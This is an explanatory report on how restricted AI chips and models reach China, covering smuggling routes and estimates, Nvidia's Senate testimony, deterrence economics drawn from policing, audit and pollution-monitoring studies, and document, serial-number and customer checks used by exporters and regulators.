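# Monitoring AI hardware supply chains against diversion of chips and models

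## How AI chips and models reach forbidden users

AI chips perform the thousands of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs the ones in greatest demand. Since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, to keep the most capable AI systems from the Chinese military and to protect an American lead in AI. Large numbers of the chips have still reached China, mostly through companies in third countries.

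Governments and sellers monitor AI chips to learn where they are and who uses them. They read shipping papers, visit data centres, measure the timing of signals from running chips, follow and seize cargo, and ask cloud companies who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It tries to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled chip, server or model to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. One of its tools is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are with the declared user, at the declared place, and being used for the declared purpose.

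### From Nvidia to the data centre

Advanced chips are usually shipped inside servers. According to GZERO Media, a server may hold only a handful of chips yet weigh several thousand pounds and take up as much room as a refrigerator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways customers buy these machines: directly from Nvidia, from companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips (such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE), or through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely deal with the final customer. They supply many resellers around the world, most of them small.

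Each resale makes the companies at the top of the supply chain less accountable under US law. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for their own sales, but once a distributor or reseller has sold the goods on, they are responsible only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS tells exporters that they must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not avoid learning the answers. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to accept in-person inspections, but GZERO Media reports that the checking is often left to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, whose incentive is to sell.

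The resellers stay liable wherever they are, because US export law applies to the goods even abroad, but enforcing that liability is much harder. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm by itself, but a criminal case needs an indictment and an extradition. Tracing the goods also requires access to company records abroad, which Avellar and Grunewald think is impractical without a formal arrangement with the foreign government. BIS is also short of money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's yearly enforcement budget was about $55 million.

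Responsibility for the chips ends once they reach China, where local vendors may sell them freely. GZERO Media notes that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, and that these purchases are on the public record.

### What US rules forbid and allow

As of December 2026, whether a Chinese buyer may lawfully import a chip depends mainly on how powerful it is. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews exports to China case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. The ceiling is a "total processing performance" of 21,000 (roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS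 presumes refusal for stronger chips, and also for weaker ones when the buyer is a foreign subsidiary of a company headquartered in China. An exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its US shipments, that an independent American laboratory will test samples, and that the recipient will screen its own remote users. According to JD Supra, the US government takes a 25 per cent fee under an arrangement that President Trump announced in December 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed licences for most sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion and for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

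Few of the AI chips that the US has approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The buyers included Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

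Earlier rules help explain the demand for smuggled chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia responded to the controls of October 2022 by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but almost no loss of arithmetic power. BIS restricted those chips a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but was well suited to running trained models, until BIS restricted it too in April 2025. From April to July, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, by a *Financial Times* count. Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, so the legal supply did not simply resume.

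### Four routes

The simplest route is to resell whole servers through a third country. A shell company in, say, Malaysia or Taiwan buys servers from a reseller, declares itself or a local client as the user, and ships them to the forbidden user. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters that they used overseas shell companies and relabelled cargo as tea or toys. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments worth $160 million. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million. The largest case so far, against three people linked to Super Micro, involves servers worth $2.5 billion.

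Chips can also be diverted through a foreign cloud company that has a data centre, a power supply and real customers. The company orders large volumes directly from Nvidia or a server builder, installs some of the machines and re-exports the rest. CNAS models this as a separate pathway because the volumes per buyer are much larger. Investigators suspect something similar happened at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. A customer check does little to catch such a buyer, since most of what the company declares about itself is true. To detect the diversion, an inspector has to know how many servers should be in the building and count them.

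Chinese companies can use AI chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips in another country and using them over a network. The hardware stays at its declared address with its declared owner, so a location check does not detect this use. Before November 2026, US rules generally did not prohibit it, and Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them abroad, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

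The remaining route is copying the models themselves. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid to train it. A rival can also learn from a model without access to its weights, by asking it large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is known as distillation. In April 2026, two House committee chairmen listed distillation alongside smuggling and remote access as Chinese methods (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). BIS created a US export control classification for model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports. Running a copied model still requires chips, but far fewer than training it did, and the model can be transferred without a physical shipment.

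### How much gets through

Researchers usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. This unit accounts for changes in which chips are smuggled. Nvidia's newer B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so the computing power smuggled into China can grow much faster than the number of chips.

CNAS made the first widely used estimate of diverted chips, for 2024. It used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing repeatedly from a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity in the two physical pathways (small purchases through shell companies and large ones through cloud-company fronts). The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips.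 The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing, used two methods in *Diversion and resale* (2026) to estimate how much computing power was diverted to China up to the end of 2025. The first took a database of alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, discounted it for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled it up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplied the number of vendors in China (between 38 and 150 for 2024) by the chips that each sells in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from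 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

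The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted computing power has been detected, with a median of 25 (a footnote to its report puts the upper end at 60). Suppose, hypothetically, that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The true total would be under 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI has no direct evidence of the detection rate in the chip trade. It took its median partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is sensible, but it relies on an analogy, and monitoring is meant to raise the detection rate.

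The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but this total is uncertain. Roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations, and no court has ruled on either amount. The Super Micro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips the company imported minus the number Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

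The estimates are also less independent than their rough agreement suggests. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI largely followed CNAS's method in modelling the Chinese market. A single case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment because prosecutors had found more smuggling, although the actual amount in 2025 had not changed. Better detection will therefore make the problem look worse at first to anyone who judges monitoring by the published totals.

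Smuggled computing power most likely totalled several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the chips that Washington approved for China in six months would, if delivered, exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling over two years. Remote access may also exceed smuggling. ChinaTalk puts it at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, compared with 460,000 from chips bought lawfully and 904,000 from chips made in China. It doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals from abroad are delayed. That doubt looks overstated, since the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre. Epoch AI leaves remote access out of its count, and none of these estimates covers copied models.

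### Nvidia's denials and its admission

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. For years Nvidia had maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China, and Huang had insisted that the servers were too big to smuggle. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that senators also held against him an earlier claim that Nvidia tracked every chip.

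The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* reproduces part of his opening statement, in which he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips ...". This wording is close to the law's knowledge standard, under which what a seller believed matters more than where the chips went. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was more critical after hearing Nvidia's general counsel. He told reporters that the company probably had the controls of a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate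 committee* (2026).

The testimony confirms that smuggling takes place, which the indictments had already made hard to dispute, but it does not show how much smuggling there is. It also helps in judging monitoring, because Nvidia's chief executive made the denials he has now withdrawn even though the company was inspecting customers' sites at the time.

### Detecting, deterring, reassuring

If an inspector visits a Malaysian data centre with a list of serial numbers and notices that forty servers are missing, the visit has detected diversion. Someone can then investigate, though the servers are probably beyond recovery. Avellar and Grunewald state that the methods they propose find violations but do not by themselves enforce anything, so investigation and punishment have to follow.

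The operator might instead have expected the visit and kept the servers where they were, or never placed the order. This is deterrence, in which a would-be diverter holds back because they expect to be caught or to lose money. It depends on how likely the smuggler thinks discovery is, which may be more or less than the actual chance, and on what else the smuggler can do. An operator who gives up re-exporting servers may rent them to the same Chinese customer. Researchers call such a shift to another route, time, product or method "displacement".

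If an inspector finds forty servers with the right labels, the report makes Nvidia, BIS and the legislators who ask about it more confident, even if the servers are dummies. An honest operator, a deterred smuggler and a smuggler with convincing dummies all produce the same clean report. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the inspection, such as the number and price of the chips on sale in China.

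## When being watched deters and when it only reassures

Economists often treat crime as a risk that people take when they expect to gain from it. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, asked how much a government should spend on police and courts, which affect the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and how heavily it should punish those convicted. The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how likely discovery must be to make diverting AI chips unprofitable.

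### The break-even chance of being caught

Suppose a smuggler buys a server at cost C and can sell it in China for V. With probability p, the authorities catch the smuggler before the sale, seize the server and impose a penalty F. The expected profit is

(1 − p)V − C − pF

because the smuggler receives V only if the server gets through, pays F only if it does not, and pays C either way. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

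p* = (V − C) / (V + F)

The numerator is the profit on a successful run. The denominator is the sale price plus the penalty, which is how much worse off a smuggler is if caught. Diversion is profitable on average only when p is below p*.

The table shows some invented examples, in thousands of dollars per server.

| Case | C | V | F | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smuggler loses the server but pays no penalty | 300 | 450 | 0 | 33% |
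| Moderate penalty | 300 | 450 | 300 | 20% |
| Heavy penalty | 300 | 450 | 1,050 | 10% |
| Moderate penalty, higher price in China | 300 | 600 | 300 | 33% |
| Moderate penalty, state-backed buyer pays double | 300 | 900 | 300 | 50% |

Monitoring can itself cause the higher price in the fourth case. When some smugglers give up, chips become scarcer in China and the price rises, so the remaining smugglers can accept a greater risk of being caught. A detection probability of 25 per cent would stop the trade at a price of $450,000 but not at $600,000. Better monitoring may therefore shrink the trade without ending it.

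The formula assumes that the authorities seize the server before the smuggler sells it. An inspector who finds a gap in a rack months later is usually too late. The smuggler then keeps the sale price, so the expected profit is V − C − pF and the break-even probability is (V − C)/F. With the moderate penalty, that probability rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If the penalty were less than the $150,000 profit, the sale would be profitable even if discovery were certain.

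Risk also accumulates over repeated shipments. A smuggler who faces a 5 per cent chance of discovery on each of ten independent shipments has a 40 per cent chance of being discovered at least once. If one discovery leads investigators to the earlier shipments, even a low chance of discovery per shipment can threaten the whole business.

### Perceived risk and heavier penalties

Deterrence depends on the smuggler's own estimate of p, the chance of being caught, and experience shapes that estimate. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog, quotes a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found that experienced offenders think punishment less likely than novices do, and that people revise their estimates according to whether they have escaped capture before. A reseller who has moved ten shipments without trouble may go on assuming a risk of 5 per cent after extra inspections have raised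 the real one to 25 per cent. The reseller is then more likely to be caught, but the inspections will not deter them until they hear about them.

In the formula, a government can offset a lower chance of detection with a higher penalty. If it raises the penalty from $300,000 to $1,050,000, it can halve the detection probability from 20 to 10 per cent without changing expected profit. Becker noted in a later lecture that a government could save money this way, by catching fewer criminals and punishing them more. He added that people who like taking risks respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher punishment, so the saving has a limit.

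Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. One reason, according to the National Institute of Justice's summary of his work, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the speed of punishment between its likelihood and its severity, and cautions that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules.

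Much of this research concerns ordinary crime, and a chip dealer with a lawyer probably knows the penalties better than a car thief does. Harsher penalties may still do little to deter chip smuggling, because they can be hard to enforce. A shell company with no assets cannot pay a large fine, and a foreign director whom no country will extradite will not go to prison. F in the formula is the penalty the smuggler expects the authorities to enforce, which may be far below the statutory maximum.

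### Partners, state buyers and other routes

The person who organises the smuggling is often not the one who gets arrested. If the authorities seize a server and jail the freight agent, and the organiser hires a replacement for $20,000, the organiser loses only the server and that fee. The break-even probability is then about 32 per cent, even if the agent faces years in prison. Jailing an offender can also prevent crimes by keeping the offender locked up, which economists call "incapacitation". In the chip trade, this effect depends on how hard the offender is to replace. Anyone can register another shell company, but few firms have a real data centre and can order hundreds of servers from Nvidia.

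A state-backed buyer may not need a profit. If the authorities seize half of its servers, it can order two for every one it needs, which raises the purchase cost from $300,000 to $600,000 per server delivered. The middlemen still want to make money, so the buyer has to pay them enough to cover their risk, as in the last row of the table. Monitoring therefore reduces the number of chips the buyer can get for its budget, and may leave it without willing sellers, but it does not make the purchase irrational.

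Smugglers can also switch to another route. A smuggler who could earn an expected profit A on another route will leave the monitored one when its expected profit falls below A, which happens once the detection probability exceeds (V − C − A)/(V + F). If A is $75,000, the smuggler in the moderate-penalty example leaves at 10 per cent, although the original route stays profitable up to 20 per cent. Inspectors can therefore drive smugglers off the route they watch without deterring anyone from smuggling, so a fall in diversion there is weak evidence of deterrence. Researchers have tried to measure the threshold for drug smugglers. For visible monitoring in general, the best evidence comes from experiments on land.

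### Patrols and guards

Police patrols in marked cars failed to deter crime or reassure residents in an experiment in Kansas City, Missouri, from October 1972 to September 1973. Police departments had long assumed that such patrols did both. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how the police sorted 15 beats, with about 148,000 residents, into five groups of three similar beats. In each group, officers came to one beat only when someone called, a single car patrolled another as usual, and the police increased their visible presence in the third to two or three times the normal level. Surveys of victims showed no significant effect on burglary, car theft, robbery or vandalism, and residents' fear of crime did not change either.

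The beats may have differed less in practice than planned. Officers still drove into the unpatrolled beats to answer calls and patrolled along their edges, and a later summary, *The Kansas City Experiment*, reports that residents did not notice the change. If criminals did not notice it either, their estimate of the risk stayed the same and they had no reason to stop.

With only five beats at each level of patrol, the experiment could also miss a small effect. *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?* (Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the original crime records. It compared only the beats with extra patrols and those with normal ones, and combined crimes into broad categories to make small differences easier to detect. It found modest effects on crime but called the results "not unequivocal". The effects were about half as large as in studies of hot-spot policing,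 which concentrates officers on the few places with the most crime. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) says hot-spot policing is thought to work by making offenders believe they are more likely to be caught in those places. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, found a similarly limited benefit when about 2,000 members of the National Guard arrived on the streets of Washington in August 2025. Opportunistic property crime fell by 24 per cent over six months.

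Guards who stand in one place all day are harder to overlook. In July 1994, terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later, the government placed police guards around the clock at Jewish and Muslim institutions. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) treated this as a natural experiment, because the government had not chosen the locations for their crime rates. In three neighbourhoods with 876 blocks, 37 of which had guards, car theft fell by 75 per cent on the guarded blocks relative to the others, but it did not fall one or two blocks away. Di Tella and Schargrodsky attributed the result to deterrence, since jailing car thieves would have reduced theft on every block, but they acknowledged that some thieves might have moved elsewhere.

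Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, looked for those thieves. They separated the unguarded blocks within three blocks of an institution from those farther away, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with the same record of theft before the attack. Theft rose on the nearby blocks by about 0.06 cars per block per month, or 13 cars a month in total. They detected no difference between the guarded blocks and the distant ones. These results are consistent with displacement, but the three researchers do not think the data justify a firm conclusion. The police may have taken officers away from nearby streets to serve as guards, and the government banned parking outside the institutions.

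Displacement alone probably cannot explain the rise. By Donohue and colleagues' figures, the guarded blocks together were losing only three or four cars a month before the attack, far fewer than the 13 extra thefts nearby. Having fewer officers on those nearby streets may also have contributed. The comparison with distant blocks is also weak, because in one neighbourhood it includes seven guarded blocks but only three distant ones.

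The dispute shows how comparing watched and unwatched places can mislead. If thieves move from a guarded block to a nearby one that researchers are using for comparison, theft decreases on the first and increases on the second, so the guards look more effective than they are. The same would happen if inspectors watched resellers in Malaysia, smugglers moved to Thailand, and BIS then compared the two countries.

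### Announced audits

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested whether audits reduced theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects. Before construction began, a random selection of villages learned that auditors would certainly check theirs. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyed local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, 27.7 per cent of the spending was missing in the ordinary villages and 19.2 per cent in those that expected an audit. Most versions of the analysis give a reduction of eight or nine percentage points, though one gives only five.

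The threat of an audit appears to have deterred theft before any auditor arrived. Olken found no significant difference in theft between villages that auditors visited both during and after construction and villages that they visited only afterwards, when it was too late to correct anything. He also found that project officials gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, which suggests that some switched from theft to a form of corruption that auditors were less likely to punish.

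Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly broken procedures and missing receipts, which could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was that auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The detection probability in the break-even formula is therefore the probability that someone inspects, finds proof and acts on it. If an inspection is certain but has a 40 per cent chance of finding proof, and proof has a 25 per cent chance of leading to a penalty, the smuggler's risk of a penalty is only 10 per cent.

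Consequences also mattered when an audit was certain. In villages where the head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent. This qualifies the finding that severity deters less than certainty, because more frequent inspections give offenders no reason to stop if being caught has no consequences.

### Known schedules and hidden checks

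The auditors in Indonesia examined each project as a whole, so no one could steal from an unwatched part. Many monitoring programs leave gaps. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air-quality stations measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and it publishes the schedule a year ahead. A station on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement.

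Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution around these stations was 1.6 per cent lower on days when they were measuring than on days when they weren't. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had been clean. The gap disappeared when a station closed, and Zou found none around stations that measured every day. Local governments also seem to have taken part, since on days when stations were measuring they were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to pollute less.

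Zou's evidence suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days and did not pollute more on other days to compensate. The monitoring therefore reduced pollution, but only on one day in six, and the official readings made the remaining days look cleaner than they were. The reduction was small on average but grew when a violation was likely, which is when a regulator most needs accurate readings. A data-centre operator who knows the date of an annual inspection has a similar opportunity, because they need a full set of servers only on that day.

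Whoever runs the monitor may also have a reason to avoid bad results. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for American air monitors that stopped recording when high pollution was expected. One in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the paper found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitoring can work better when it is continuous and someone acts on the results. *Informed Enforcement* finds that after China introduced real-time air monitors, officials took more enforcement action against local firms, chose their targets better and reduced total pollution.

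Covert monitoring avoids showing smugglers where the gaps are. A smuggler who doesn't know that customs officers have hidden a tracker in a crate will ship it as planned and may lead investigators to the buyer. Because smugglers don't know about the tracking, it deters nobody until arrests or court papers reveal the method. They may then start searching their crates or change routes. Investigators can catch more people by keeping the method secret, but publicising it may deter smugglers they would never have caught.

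A regulator can announce that it inspects but keep the dates and places secret, so that the operator has to keep the servers in place every day. Random inspections cost more to organise, which is why the EPA settled on a fixed cycle, and they require a host who will let inspectors in at short notice. They deter only if operators believe they are frequent enough, so secrecy is unlikely to make up for carrying out very few inspections.

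### When reassurance is useful

Monitoring can be worth paying for even if it deters nobody. Suppose 100 foreign companies apply to buy chips, 10 of them intend to divert the chips, and BIS will grant licences only if it thinks fewer than 5 per cent of the approved buyers will divert them. If BIS cannot tell the applicants apart, it refuses them all, and 90 honest companies get no chips. If an inspection identifies six of the 10 diverters and clears every honest company, BIS can license the other 94, of whom four, or about 4 per cent, will divert chips. The inspection has allowed 90 lawful sales, and BIS's confidence in the approved buyers is justified.

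If all ten diverters can fool the inspector, BIS licenses all 100 companies because it believes the risk is about 4 per cent when it is still 10. More chips are diverted than if there had been no inspection and no licences. False reassurance therefore does harm as well as wasting money, because it removes the caution that was limiting the loss. Refusing the licences might not have prevented all of this diversion, though, since some of the ten might have turned to another route.

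A favourable report lets Nvidia keep selling and BIS defend its licensing decisions, so neither has an immediate reason to pay for a test that might prove it wrong. An outside check on the inspectors is most useful when a favourable report would lead to larger exports, because an error would then do the most harm.

### Telling deterrence from reassurance

Engineers dug up the roads Olken studied, and satellites measured the pollution Zou studied, so neither had to rely on the official monitors. For chips, the nearest equivalent to these independent measurements is how many are on sale in China and at what price. If monitoring deters smugglers, chips should become scarcer and more expensive there, provided that demand and the lawful supply have not changed. If BIS approves more exports and officials become more confident while Chinese dealers have as much stock as before, the monitoring has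 probably reassured officials without deterring smugglers.

Regulators could also test their own inspections. BIS could choose resellers at random, warn half of them that an inspection is coming, and later count the servers at the customers of both groups. If fewer servers were missing in the warned group, the warning had deterred diversion, at least among those customers. To find out whether operators merely prepare for visits, inspectors could return without notice a week after a scheduled one. Missing servers would show that the first report was misleading, but servers still in place would not prove deterrence. In both tests, BIS would also have to check other countries and rented computing power, because smugglers might have switched routes instead of stopping.

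Seizures are much easier to count, but the count cannot be used to tell whether monitoring deters diversion. It is the number of attempted shipments multiplied by the chance of catching each one, and outsiders usually know neither. The following figures are invented.

| Chance of seizure | Attempted shipments | Seizures | Shipments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
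| 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |

Starting from the first row, suppose customs officers double the chance of seizure. If smugglers carry on as before, seizures double, although almost as many shipments get through. If smugglers respond to the greater risk by halving their attempts, seizures stay at 50 and the policy looks useless, although the number getting through has fallen by more than half. Seizures would also double if the chance of seizure stayed the same and smugglers sent twice as many shipments. A year with no seizures could mean that smugglers were deterred from trying at all or that officers missed every shipment.

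Seizures are more informative when officers choose at random which shipments to open. If they open 500 out of 10,000 similar shipments and find diverted chips in ten, about 200 of the 10,000 probably contain them. The estimate depends on the officers recognising diversion, which is difficult if the servers are real, the papers are in order and only the final customer is false.

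## Checking papers, customers and customs statistics

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a server rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules keep from China, was in a Shanghai data centre. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced the numbers to a customer in Malaysia that had received the rack in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit it needed and had signed an agreement against resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte does not know how the rack reached Shanghai.

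The papers were apparently in order and did not prevent the diversion, but the serial numbers identified the first buyer about a year later. Checks on papers, customers and trade statistics are cheap because nobody has to inspect a chip, but they are easy to evade because they depend on what companies choose to declare.

### Following a shipment on paper

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, accredited auditors or an exporter's compliance staff trace a random sample of exported chips through the paperwork. Suppose an American exporter sells 40 servers to a cloud company in Malaysia.

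| Document | What an auditor can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence and end-user statement | BIS authorised this buyer to receive 40 servers for a stated purpose | Whether the buyer told the truth |
| Export filing | The exporter declared the same buyer, quantity and destination to the US government before shipping | Whether the crates match the declaration |
| Purchase order and invoice | The buyer ordered the servers and the exporter billed for them | Whether the buyer has already promised them to someone else |
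| Air waybill (for air freight) or bill of lading (for sea and other freight) | A carrier accepted cargo of this description for this recipient | Whether the description is accurate, since carriers rarely open crates |
| Warehouse receipt | 40 servers arrived at the declared address | Whether they stayed there |

The auditor looks for mismatches, such as 40 servers on the invoice and 36 on the warehouse receipt. This can expose careless sellers and goods that disappear in transit, but not a buyer who takes delivery of all 40 servers and re-exports them a month later, because every document in the table is then correct.

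American export filings also have a large gap. They cover goods that leave the United States, but Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia generates no American filing. Only government agencies can see the filings that do exist, so private auditors would need special access.

Smugglers can also forge the papers. In October 2026, customs officers inspecting cargo at Malaysia's main airport found and seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness, meaning that a moderately resourced smuggler can defeat them alone. They think the checks are most useful for confirming that American companies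 and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. False documents also leave evidence for prosecutors, which probably deters large companies more than shell companies, which can simply close.

### A register of serial numbers

BIS knows from licences and export filings how many chips it has authorised and who was supposed to receive them. These records cover past shipments and do not show which chips are in a building today. One exception is data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register linking the serial number of every controlled chip to its current owner.

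Most later checks depend on such a register. Inspectors need it to notice missing servers, and measuring a chip's location is useful only if someone has recorded where the chip belongs. A register would also expose some forgeries. If a smuggler moves a serial-number label from a real server to a dummy, and the real server's number later appears in a Chinese loan document, the register will show the same number in two places.

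The register is hard to keep up to date. Nvidia and the server builders can record the first buyer, but after that the register is accurate only if every reseller reports every sale. That requires cooperation from foreign companies and governments, which Avellar and Grunewald think may not be feasible everywhere. In the case of the Shanghai rack, BIS could have looked up the Malaysian customer's name immediately, but the register would still have listed the rack in Malaysia until somebody found it elsewhere.

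A register could still deter some buyers. A server stays in use for years, and its serial number may appear at any time in a repair request, a resale or a bank's records. The company that bought it would remain at risk throughout, if it still existed and had something to lose.

### Knowing the customer

Before a sale, exporters usually collect the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, affiliations and financial statements. Some also look the company up in a local business registry. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters also identify the parent companies, major shareholders and directors, and compare the names with US blacklists. The most important is the Entity List, which names companies that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence from BIS. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen can automate the search.

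Ownership searches work badly on a company with no history, and they often produce suspicion rather than proof. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that analyses public records, studied Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found a web of owners who "may have ties" to China. A seller who learns this must still decide whether to refuse a very large order.

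The law requires sellers to at least ask about red flags, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business or a configuration unsuitable for the declared country. BIS guidance forbids "self-blinding", such as a manager telling salespeople to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. A manager who does this is still subject to the "knowledge" standard.

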